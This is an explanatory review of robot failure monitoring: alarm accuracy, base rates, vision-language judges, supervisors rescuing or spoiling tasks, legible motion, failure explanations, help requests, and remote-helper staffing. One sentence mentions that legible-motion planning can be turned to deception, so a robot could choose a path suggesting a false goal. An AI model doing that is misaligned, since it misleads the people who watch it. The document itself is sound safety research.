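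The results on a real arm were much weaker. The monitor's main version had an AUROC of 70% when the arm put a pot and a lid on a stove and 60% when it stacked cups. With so few attempts, neither result was clearly better than guessing. The best version caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm. In the cup task, it caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first. An operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which protected the robot but left the monitor few examples of failure to learn from.

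The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. They were correct for 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check. A helper who trusts a wrong explanation might look for a dropped lid when the arm never picked it up.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a much simpler monitor, a timer that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their own monitor. A timer is still worth having because it catches a stuck robot whatever the policy's internal signals look like, though it doesn't catch a robot that delivers the wrong vial on time.

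### Asking another model to judge

A separate vision-language model can check the result against the instruction without access to the policy's internal signals. Pacaud and colleagues built one such model, Guardian. It receives the instruction, a description of the current step, and camera images from before and after it. It then writes out its reasoning and classifies the step as a success or failure. Guardian can also check the plan before the robot moves.

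To train it, the researchers turned successful demonstrations into more than 36,000 examples, about half of them failures. In simulation, they changed the movement so that, for example, the gripper stayed open or took the wrong object. They created failures from recordings of real robots, without having to break anything, by keeping the images and changing the instruction, or by replacing the final image with the first one to show a step without progress.

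Guardian correctly classified 77% to 86% of steps in three sets of images and videos from outside its training data, mostly of real robots. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, got 77% to 80%. In one of its errors, Guardian classified a grasp as successful when the robot had failed to pick up a plate.

Such a judge is slow. Guardian took 4.3 seconds per check with written reasoning and 0.68 seconds without it, but leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy on completed steps by about two percentage points. Guardian also checks each step only after it ends, so it cannot stop a vial from falling partway through.

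Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of checks and its errors are independent, an attempt with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Park and colleagues had another vision-language model judge every frame and counted an attempt as failed if the model classified even one frame as a failure. This method had a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.3 seconds per check, compared with 84% and a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. Requiring several failure verdicts in a row might have improved accuracy but would have delayed detection further.

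Wan and colleagues similarly find across their survey that verdicts that need less computation and come earlier and more often carry less information about the task itself. A hospital could combine monitors, such as a fast internal monitor that slows the arm and a slower judge that checks the vial before the drawer closes, but each additional monitor can add false alarms.

### When half the alarms are false

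Suppose the pharmacy arm attempts 1,000 tasks and fails in 5% of them. A monitor that catches 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5% produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Successful attempts | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

Someone who answers an alarm will therefore find a real failure slightly less than half the time. For a failure rate f, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate a, the share of alarms that are real is

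fd / (fd + (1 − f)a)

If a better policy fails in only 1% of tasks, the same monitor produces 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Only 15% of its alarms are then real, so it may be a nuisance even if it was good enough for the worse policy. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for about half the alarms to be real again.

Studies of monitors usually test them on far more failures than a working robot should have. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulation with π0.5, about 30% of attempts failed, and at the reported detection and false-alarm rates, roughly 93% of alarms would be real. In a hospital where 5% of attempts fail, only 63% of alarms would be real at the same rates. Half of the real-robot data in *SAFE* and half of Guardian's training examples were failures.

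The chosen threshold matters just as much. Park and colleagues averaged their results over permitted false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. If a monitor raised false alarms in 20% of successful attempts, 1,000 tasks with 50 failures would produce 190 false alarms, and at most about a fifth of all alarms would be real. The rates in their tests could be lower than permitted. For example, a balanced accuracy of 97.2% requires an average false alarm rate below 6%. A buyer should ask for the false alarm rate measured on ordinary working days and the number of failures the monitor missed.

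Alarms may still save time overall even if some are false. Using the earlier figures, suppose a call takes 2 minutes of a nurse's time and an unnoticed failure takes 100. The roughly 93 alarms take about 185 minutes, and catching all 45 failures in time saves up to 4,500. The alarms save time overall if an unnoticed failure takes more than about 4 minutes. If only 15 of the 45 failures are caught early enough to help, that threshold rises to about 12 minutes.

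### What an alarm can still change

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on when the harm happens, which can be well after the failure. An alarm one second after a vial hits the floor is too late to save the vial. But if the arm has put the wrong vial in a drawer, an alarm ten minutes later can still protect the patient, as long as someone reaches the ward before the patient gets the drug. Even a late alarm can reveal a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. Most studies report the delay in steps, but a hospital also needs to know how long people have to act.

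An alarm must also lead to an action that improves the outcome. It saves the task only if the robot would have failed alone but succeeds with the intervention. If the robot would have succeeded anyway, intervening can only waste time or spoil the attempt.

Researchers can test whether an intervention helps by saving a simulator's state at the moment of the alarm and running the rest of the attempt with and without the intervention. According to Shen and colleagues, *RESCUE* (2026), by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison. It found that alarms can come too late and that unnecessary interventions can disrupt attempts that were going well. A test on a real robot can only approximate this comparison because some physical states, such as that of a spilled liquid, can't be restored exactly.

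Even an early alarm may not prevent a failure. Shen and colleagues also describe *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction* (2026), in which Soddy and colleagues predicted the failures of a VLA called MemoryVLA early on, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably raised its success rate. One possible reason is that an alarm doesn't give a policy a skill it lacks.

Shen and colleagues' own system, RoboHarness-Zero, had more success. It uses a general vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to supervise an already trained VLA. By default, GPT-6 Astra checks the robot's camera images after every eight seconds of movement and judges whether the current step has progressed. If the robot has stalled, the model first rewords the instruction. For example, when the robot touched a tap and withdrew without turning it on, the model shortened the instruction to "Turn on the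 sink faucet", and the water ran. After two failed physical attempts at a step, the model can write code to move the arm directly for a limited time before handing control back to the VLA.

The researchers ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with and without this supervisor in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. With the supervisor, the policy succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded alone. The overall success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. In one possible false alarm, the supervisor sent an instruction to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

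Let b be the success rate without supervision and s the share of failures that supervision rescues. The share r of successes that it must preserve to break even is

r = 1 − s(1 − b)/b

In this experiment, r was about 68%, and the system preserved 90% of successes. A supervisor has to be more reluctant to step in when the policy is better. If a policy already succeeds in 95% of tasks, a system with the same rescue rate would have to preserve almost 98% of successes to avoid doing more harm than good. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would rescue about 22, so it could spoil no more than 22 of the 950 that would have succeeded without it.

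Chance also accounts for some of the rescued and lost scenes. As a control, the researchers repeated the original instruction every eight seconds without a judge. This run succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes that the policy had previously failed and failed in 19 of the 115 that it had solved. Some of the 37 rescues would therefore probably have happened without supervision, and all 11 of the lost scenes also failed in the control run. The supervised robot and the control run had different results in 32 scenes, and the supervised robot succeeded in 30 of them. This comparison is better evidence that the supervisor helped than the 37 rescues alone.

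### Retrying, handing over or stopping

A retry makes sense if the failure has left the scene much as it was and the policy can sometimes do the task. The policy's overall success rate does not show whether the second condition holds. Suppose two policies each succeed in half of all tasks on the first attempt. The first has a 50% chance at every attempt, so with up to three retries it succeeds in 94% of tasks. The second always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half, so retries do not help it.

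Shen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Supervision rescued 22 of 40 scenes where the robot had failed physically at a task that the policy had managed in other attempts, but only 2 of 10 where the policy had never managed the task. The second group is small, but a hospital could similarly check whether the arm has ever opened a certain type of packet. If it hasn't, a retry is probably a waste of time.

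Pacaud and colleagues tested retries on a real arm that packed food, arranged fruit and stacked cups. The arm made 60 attempts in normal conditions and 60 while a person moved or swapped objects. After each negative verdict, the robot tried again or made a new plan, up to three times.

| Judge | Successes in normal conditions | Successes with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
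| General model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The general model helped when people disturbed the robot but seems to have made it fail more often in normal conditions. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. The difference of six successes could be partly chance, but false alarms would have this effect, since they do the most harm when most attempts are going well. A hospital that tests a monitor only by disturbing the robot could therefore buy one that makes the robot fail more often in normal use.

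RoboHarness-Zero's recovery attempts succeeded less often when it took over the arm (20 of 65) than when it only reworded the instruction (19 of 31). However, it usually took over after more serious failures, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods. In three of the failed scenes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, which made another try impossible. In a separate check with a different supervising model, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed movements after the supervisor stepped in.

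Supervision also took a long time. GPT-6 Astra received an average of 71 requests per attempt, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. A simulated kitchen can be paused during the wait, but a real robot would have to stand still or continue unsupervised.

Handing over to a person is the obvious choice for a task the policy can't do. Hoque and colleagues' surgical robot did better when it could ask for help, but a trained person was ready to take over. The monitor studies provide little evidence about this choice. *SAFE* proposes that an alarm should end the attempt or bring in a person, but its experiments measure only the alarms. Ahmed and colleagues also leave recovery to future work.

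None of these studies shows how useful stopping is on its own. Shen et al. and Pacaud et al. count completed tasks, so an arm that stops with a vial safely in its gripper scores no better than one that drops it. To measure the benefit of stopping, researchers would have to record what each alarm prevented and what condition the robot left the task in.

Until such results exist, the response has to depend on what the robot could damage next. If the pharmacy arm misses a vial that is still standing on the shelf, it can try again once or twice. If the vial has fallen over, the arm should stop and call someone, because another attempt might crush it or load a cracked vial. If the alarm comes after the wrong vial has left for the ward, the system has to stop the arm, lock the drawer and alert the ward. If a nurse has already taken the vial, only the alert can still help.

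## Making intentions and failures readable to people

When a monitor stops the pharmacy arm, a pharmacist beside it sees only that it has stopped. It might be waiting for its next order, or it might have dropped a vial behind the shelf. People near a robot usually can't see its alarms or plans, so they have to judge what it is doing and whether something has gone wrong from its movements, lights, sounds and messages. Sometimes they can catch a failure that no monitor has detected. If the arm is moving towards the wrong vial, a pharmacist who can tell early where it is heading can still stop it.

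### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

When a table holds only one cup, a robot's straight reach towards it is both predictable and legible. With two cups side by side, a straight reach towards the right-hand cup looks at first much like a reach towards the left-hand one. A path that first bends to the right looks odd to someone who already knows the goal, but it shows everyone else sooner which cup the robot will take. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare this to handwriting, which people make some effort to write more clearly when someone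 else has to read it.

Transparency is broader than legibility. A robot is transparent to the extent that people can find out its state, abilities and reasons, whether from its movements, a screen or a log. A medicine robot that keeps a detailed log may be transparent to an engineer even though a visitor in the corridor can't tell which way it is about to turn. An explanation is a statement of why something happened.

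### How an observer guesses the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa's model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost, such as its length. For every possible goal G, the observer considers how much of a detour the robot would have made if G were its goal:

D(G) = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

The bigger the detour, the less likely the goal:

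P(G | path so far) is proportional to P(G) × e^(−D(G))

Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave to the goal before the robot moved.

Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the right one. Each centimetre of path carries a penalty of 1, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets. The table compares four possible hand positions after the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward.

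| Distance to the right of centre | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 cm (straight path) | 0 cm | 0.4 cm | 60% |
| 5 cm | 0.9 cm | 2.5 cm | 84% |
| 10 cm | 4.2 cm | 7.4 cm | 96% |
| 30 cm | 30.4 cm | 37.4 cm | 99.9% |

A path that bends 5 centimetres to the right is less than a centimetre longer than the straight one, but it makes the goal much clearer.

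The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

legibility = (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each P is the probability of the true goal at one moment, and each f is the weight of that moment. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 after 10, 20 and 30 centimetres of forward movement, the straight path scores 0.72, while a path that bends 5 centimetres to the right and then runs straight ahead to the cup scores 0.89. Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the most predictable path and changes it step by step to raise the score. The resulting movements are exaggerated, as an animator might draw them, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

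The model fails in the last row of the table. According to the formula, a hand 30 centimetres to the right is almost certainly reaching for the right-hand cup, because going to the left-hand cup would be an even longer detour. A real observer might instead conclude that the robot is broken or is reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a path can be.

### What people inferred in the experiments

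Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewards early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Participants rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for matching their expectations. Both effects were small, explaining about 2% of the variation between answers.

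For HERB, the direct path did not match expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach, and each described a different movement. One thought the robot's large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a problem because calculating a legible path with this method requires knowing what people consider efficient for that robot.

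A second experiment, with 297 usable answers, used seven paths of the moving dot to test the limit on cost. People inferred the goal better as the limit rose to a moderate value, but raising it further did not help. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

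*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a doctoral thesis, found that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and a robot did a physical task together, and increased people's trust and comfort.

### What a stopped robot has to show

Legible motion conveys a goal, but after a failure people need to know more than that. Someone who finds the medicine robot standing in front of a closed door has five questions, which its screen and light could answer like this:

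| Question | Possible signal |
|---|---|
| Has it failed? | A red light that the robot never uses for charging or ordinary waiting |
| What was it trying to do? | "Delivery to ward 3" |
| Why did it stop? | "This door is closed" |
| May it move again? | "Will stay here until you press Continue" |
| What should I do? | "Open the door, or use your badge to take the medicines" |

A robot that has stopped for good looks the same as one that is about to drive off. The Cruise taxi, for example, stopped after its collision and then moved again. A robot must signal that it will stay where it is only if its control system will keep it there, because someone might rely on the signal and kneel in front of the wheels.

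Signals that report a fault also need to keep working after it happens. If the main computer runs both the wheels and the screen, a crash can leave the robot stopped in the corridor with its screen still showing a normal delivery. A warning light with its own battery and a simple circuit that detects the crash would at least show people that the robot has failed.

### Showing what the robot cannot do

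A robot can also use movement to show what it was trying to do and why it failed. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) studied tasks in which the gripper gets stuck, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy or turning a locked door handle. If the robot stops with its gripper on the cup, an observer may not know whether it was trying to lift the cup, push it or just touch it.

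Their program keeps the gripper in place and makes the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the gripper should have made. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the gripper stays where it is. For each of these body parts, the program calculates a reward:

reward = |v₁| × |v₂| × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here v₁ is the movement of the body part, v₂ is the movement the gripper would have made, and θ is the angle between them. The program searches for a smooth, collision-free motion with the highest total reward. In the version tested with people, k was 3, so a movement 60 degrees off the right direction counts for an eighth as much as one of the same length in the right direction. This makes the robot choose movements that are large enough to notice but still point the right way.

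More obvious ways to imitate success worked less well. When the program copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down instead of up. When it copied how each part of the arm would normally move while pushing a shelf, the robot swung to the left.

In two smaller experiments, people preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three repetitions instead of one. The main experiment showed 120 participants videos of a simulated robot. Half saw the new motions, and the rest saw the robot simply reach for the object three times. Of those who saw the new motions, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of the other group. They also ranked the actual cause of the failure second on average among five possible causes, while the other group ranked it third. Another of the five causes, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also a reasonable answer.

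The method covers few failures. It cannot show that the camera didn't recognise a label or that the gripper never grasped the vial. It also requires the robot to keep moving after it has failed, which may be unsafe. If the medicine robot rocks back and forth at a closed door, someone on the other side could open the door and get hit. Near people, it will often be better for the robot to stay still and show a message on its screen.

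### Which explanations help people find the fault

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what an explanation should contain for readers with no training in robotics. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy.

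The researchers compared no explanation with four kinds of explanation. Applied to a jammed drawer on the medicine robot, these would read roughly as follows:

- **Failed action only:** the robot could not open the drawer.
- **Failed action and context:** the robot could not open the drawer because a box is jammed inside.
- **Failed action and history:** the robot accepted your badge but could not open the drawer.
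- **All three:** the robot accepted your badge but could not open the drawer because a box is jammed inside.

Each participant first judged six failures without help, then twelve more with either their assigned type of explanation or none. The researchers analyzed results from 70 people after excluding ten who made no errors in the first round. Explanations with context improved people's ability to find the cause more than no explanation or the failed action alone. Adding the last successful action also helped compared with no explanation, probably because people then know which steps they don't need to check. The full explanation seemed to work best overall, particularly for faults inside the robot that were not visible in the pictures. The evidence that explanations helped people choose the right remedy was weaker.

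Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full explanation from the robot's data. In an office that was not part of its training, ten versions of the network gave the right explanation in about 82% of cases on average. In a second study with 41 people, the best version's explanations helped people find faults about as much as hand-written ones did. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. At 82% accuracy, almost one explanation in five would be wrong, and a nurse who trusted a wrong one might look for a jammed box when the lock had failed.

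The network selected from causes that the researchers had listed beforehand, each with a single remedy. A robot on a ward will meet faults that nobody has listed. It should then report only what it has detected, for example that the drawer didn't open, without giving a cause.

*RFM-HRI* (2026) is a dataset of people's reactions to a robot that fails while fetching medical items. Nearly 64% preferred the robot to tell them openly what was happening. Confusion accounted for about 31% of reactions and frustration for 19%, and people felt less in control when the robot failed. Their preferences did not differ measurably between types of failure, which suggests that one standard message format may be enough. Confusion decreased over repeated trials, but frustration grew. An explanation may therefore help a nurse the first time a drawer jams, but the hospital needs to fix a drawer that keeps jamming.

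### How visible failures affect trust

Visible failures can reduce people's trust in a robot, even if they do less harm than hidden ones. In the betting study from the first section, Violette and colleagues also showed some people a failure followed by a success in the same video. The table shows how much confidence in the robot changed after the first video, on the scale from −5 to 5.

| What the robot did first | Failure only | Failure, then success |
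|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper (slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds (lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug (mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler (mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos (mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People who saw only a success became more confident by 1.31 points. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9, so the order of neighbouring rows could be chance, and the overall evidence for a difference between the five failures was weak. Still, the participants' written reasons fit the pattern. Nearly half of those who saw the slip or the freeze gave the failure as a reason to bet against the robot, compared with 3 of 30 who saw the stapler go into the bin. One possible explanation comes from a participant who wrote that the robot had shown it could move things, even if it might not pick the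 right one.

A robot that freezes with a bottle within reach does less harm than one that throws away the wrong object, but people lost more confidence in the robot that froze. If a hospital chose robots by how much its staff trusted them, it could end up favouring robots that smoothly do the wrong thing over robots that stop. However, the robot in the video froze without a light or a message, so the study doesn't show how much trust people would lose in a robot that explained its stop well.

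Trust also recovered quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with at least medium confidence. Those who had first seen a failure without a success remained slightly less confident (3.88, compared with 4.58 for the others). This recovery is welcome if the fault was a one-off, but two successes are little evidence of that. A robot that fails in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row, so staff may regain confidence while the fault is still there.

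The participants had little at stake and couldn't stop the robot, whereas a nurse who sees a robot pick up the wrong object might step in. Trust may also be harder to regain on a ward where someone has had to clean up after the failure.

### Two incidents in public

In March 2026, a humanoid robot in Macau startled an elderly woman who was looking at her phone. According to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026), police said the robot hadn't touched or injured her, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment. The operator told police he was running a test and planned to use the robot to promote his business.

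In The Indian Express (2026), the head of the education centre that owned the robot said that the woman had stopped on a narrow pavement and the robot had simply waited behind her. Its lights may have startled her when she turned round. The robot was following programmed instructions under remote supervision. A video of the confrontation shows it waving its arms at her, and only his account supports the claim that it was standing still before she noticed it.

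If his account is right, the robot kept out of her way and still frightened her. Legible motion could not have helped, because she had her back to the robot and was looking at her phone. When she turned round, she saw it standing close behind her, but she had not seen it move and so could not infer its goal from its motion. In the observer model, she could rely only on what she already expected such a robot to do, and it may have seemed to be following her. A robot that has to wait behind someone should therefore keep its distance and make a quiet sound before it comes close. The operator could also have spoken to her.

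*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which a person and a robot pass each other in a hallway. The researchers expected people to benefit more from a robot that shows early which side it will pass on than from one that shows its final destination. That seems plausible for strangers on a pavement, who mainly need to know whether the robot will get in their way.

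The second incident happened at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes a video of a dancing robot that knocked over tableware and scattered utensils across diners' tables. One employee tried to hold the robot while using her phone, apparently to find its controls in an app. Two colleagues came to help, but the robot kept moving its arms. The company said the robot had not malfunctioned and had only been standing closer to diners than usual.

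A robot can carry out a programmed dance correctly and still hit a table that someone has put within its reach. That may well be what happened here. If so, the robot had no fault to report, and a screen that displays only faults would have shown nothing unusual. The employees needed to know how to stop the robot, not why it was moving, and if the controls were in an app, nobody could have worked out how to stop it by looking at it.

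A clearly marked stop button might have ended the scene within seconds, but a humanoid's stop button should not cut the power in a way that makes the robot fall on whoever presses it. A second control on the wall or on a staff member's belt would let people stop the robot without reaching past its moving arms.

### Time, viewpoint and overestimated ability

Legible motion usually takes longer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a system in which a person and a robot steer an arm together. The robot infers which object the person wants and moves in a way that shows its inference. This raised the average task time by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds, but reduced the user's effort by 27%, because people could see that the robot had identified the right object and let it continue.

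Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a misunderstanding. If a nurse loses 30 seconds whenever she misreads the robot, and her time is as valuable as the robot's, the extra 1.2 seconds are worthwhile when they prevent a misunderstanding in at least 4% of movements. The robot can also save time by moving directly when nobody is watching or when there is only one possible goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to adjust how clearly a movement shows its goal, tested on simulated reaching tasks.

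Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. Someone facing the robot across the table can see its hand bend away from the left cup, but from the side, one cup is behind the other and the bend only brings the hand slightly closer or further away. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view and calculates legibility there. This works for one observer whose position the robot knows. If a pharmacist and a patient are watching from different sides, the best path for one may be uninformative for the other, and a light beside the chosen drawer may serve both better.

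A more serious objection is that readable robots can seem more capable than they are. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and trust the robot more. But a legible reach towards a vial shows only which vial the robot has chosen. It may be the wrong vial, and the robot may still drop it. Dragan's thesis also applies the mathematics of legible motion to deception, since a program that can calculate what an observer will infer can choose a path that suggests the wrong goal.

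Even motions designed to show a robot's limits can have this effect. In the 2018 study by Kwon and colleagues, participants rated the robot that acted out its failed attempt as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the one that simply repeated its reach. They were also more willing to work with it, although both robots had failed at the same task. Some of that goodwill is reasonable, because a robot is easier to help when its problem is obvious. But the ratings do not show whether people understood what the robot could do. To test that, researchers could ask participants to predict which new tasks the robot will manage, then compare the predictions with its performance.

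## The people who are asked for help

A robot's request for help works only if the person it asks understands the request, is willing to help, is free to do so, and gives the right answer. If each of these conditions held for 90% of requests, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 66%. Even a robot that asks at exactly the right moments could therefore fail about a third of the times it asks.

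### Wording the request

If the medicine robot stops at a closed door and says "Help me", a visitor doesn't know whether to open the door, move a chair or call someone. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) developed a method for choosing the sentence a listener is most likely to understand correctly. They tried it on small robots that assemble an IKEA table together. The job has 48 steps and takes about ten minutes without failures, but in the experiments there was a failure roughly every two minutes.

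The program works in four steps:

1. It compares the state it expects before and after each action with what a motion-capture system measures. If a robot should be holding a table leg and isn't, the action has failed.
2. It works out what a person could do to fix the problem, such as handing over a particular leg.
3. It builds candidate sentences from a small grammar, with verbs such as "give" and "flip" and phrases such as "the white leg" and "near the black table".
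4. It scores the candidates, and the robot speaks the best one and waits up to 60 seconds for help.

The scoring uses a model of language the team had built earlier to let robots follow spoken instructions. That model estimates how well a phrase fits an object or an action. The new method uses it in reverse, going from a desired action to a sentence, so the researchers call the method inverse semantics.

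A simple score would be how well the sentence fits the desired action. But this favours short sentences, because every extra phrase multiplies the score by another number that is at most 1. The better score also considers what else the sentence could mean:

P(listener does the right thing) = fit with the right action / total fit with all possible actions

Suppose there are two white legs, and the robot needs the one on the black table. "Give me the white leg" fits both legs with a score of 0.9, so the listener has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the intended leg with a score of 0.8 and the other with 0.05, so the chance rises to 0.8/0.85, or 94%. The first sentence ranks higher on the simple score, but the second ranks higher on the listener-based score. Adding up all the possible meanings takes a lot of computation, so the program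 does it only for the sentences with the highest simple scores.

In an online test, people saw a picture of a scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| Request | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Simple score | 52% |
| Score with a model of the listener | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

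The gap between the last two rows is large. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it, and the grammar included no better preposition. A modern language model has a much larger vocabulary, but it can still write a fluent sentence that fits two objects equally well, so it is still useful to check how a listener would interpret the sentence.

Sixteen people then spent 15 minutes each near the real robots, working on a different assembly task and helping only when a robot asked. Half of them heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard the more specific, listener-based requests. People who heard the listener-based requests made no error in 78% of their interventions, compared with 57% for the other group. They also took 25 seconds on average instead of 33, and solved 80% of the problems in time instead of 70%, but with so few participants these two differences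 could be due to chance. The figures for errors and speed exclude requests to hand a part to a robot, which made up about half of all requests and were hard for people even after practice.

One participant in the "help me" group complained that they couldn't tell which robot had the problem. Some participants replied with questions, which the robots could not answer. The researchers had to step in 19 times to prevent damage to the hardware and 15 times because old software got stuck in a loop. An untrained participant could not have fixed that loop, however the robot worded its request. A robot therefore has to choose whom to ask as well as what to say. The medicine robot, for example, can ask a visitor to open a door but needs an engineer to restart its scanner.

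### Asking people who have their own work

Tellex and colleagues' participants had agreed to help before the experiment started. The CoBots, wheeled robots at Carnegie Mellon University, depend on people who have not agreed in advance. The robots have no arms, so they have to ask passers-by to press lift buttons for them. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011), by Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey, treats the helper's accuracy and availability as uncertain quantities for the robot to learn.

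A robot can then estimate how much of people's time each interruption would take and compare the possible helpers. Suppose the medicine robot is waiting for a lift. Someone passes every two minutes, and one person in four agrees to help, so on average the robot asks four people and waits eight minutes. If each of the three who refuse loses 5 seconds, and the one who helps loses 40, including the time to get back to what they were doing, the request takes 55 seconds of people's time. The robot could instead call a porter, who always comes within three minutes but loses three minutes of work. Asking passers-by saves 125 seconds of people's time but delays the delivery by five more minutes. Calling the porter is therefore better if each minute of delay is worth more than 25 seconds of someone's time, which it would be for urgent medicine but probably not for clean linen.

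Being asked for help can become more of a burden with repetition, though. In the dataset of reactions to a robot that failed while fetching medical items, frustration grew over repeated trials. Someone who has pressed the button three times this morning may walk past the fourth time, so a robot that estimates willingness from first encounters will overestimate it. A robot could record how often it has asked in each place and treat further requests there as more burdensome, or send the fourth request to somebody whose job includes answering it.

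### How many helpers a fleet needs

Paid remote helpers solve the problem of willingness, but there must be enough of them. The average number who are busy at any moment is

number of robots × requests per robot per hour × hours per answer

If 1,000 robots each ask for help once every five hours, they make 200 requests per hour. At 30 seconds per answer, those requests take 100 minutes of work per hour, which keeps 1.7 helpers busy. If each robot asks 20 times an hour, the same fleet keeps 167 helpers busy. The number of helpers needed depends as much on how often each robot asks as on the number of robots, so a developer who halves the rate of requests per robot can double the fleet without hiring anyone.

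These are averages, and requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and answers vary in length as phone calls usually do, two helpers can handle the first fleet's average load, but robots will wait more than a minute on average for an answer. A third helper reduces the average wait to about 7 seconds. The second fleet needs proportionally much less spare capacity, because random peaks from different robots mostly cancel out in a large group. With 180 helpers instead of 167, its average wait is under a second.

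Waymo (2026), which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 would have 23 agents, which is plenty if each vehicle makes one request every five hours but far too few if each makes 20 an hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 agents, working without breaks, can handle at most 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. Nobody outside the company can tell how close it normally comes to that limit. Seven companies replied to an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often remote helpers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

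The waiting-time calculation also assumes that the robots run into trouble independently of each other. If one event affects them all, the peaks no longer cancel out and the large group loses its advantage.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

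At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director testified that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage well. As the outage lasted into the evening, more and more cars requested checks and overloaded the system. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

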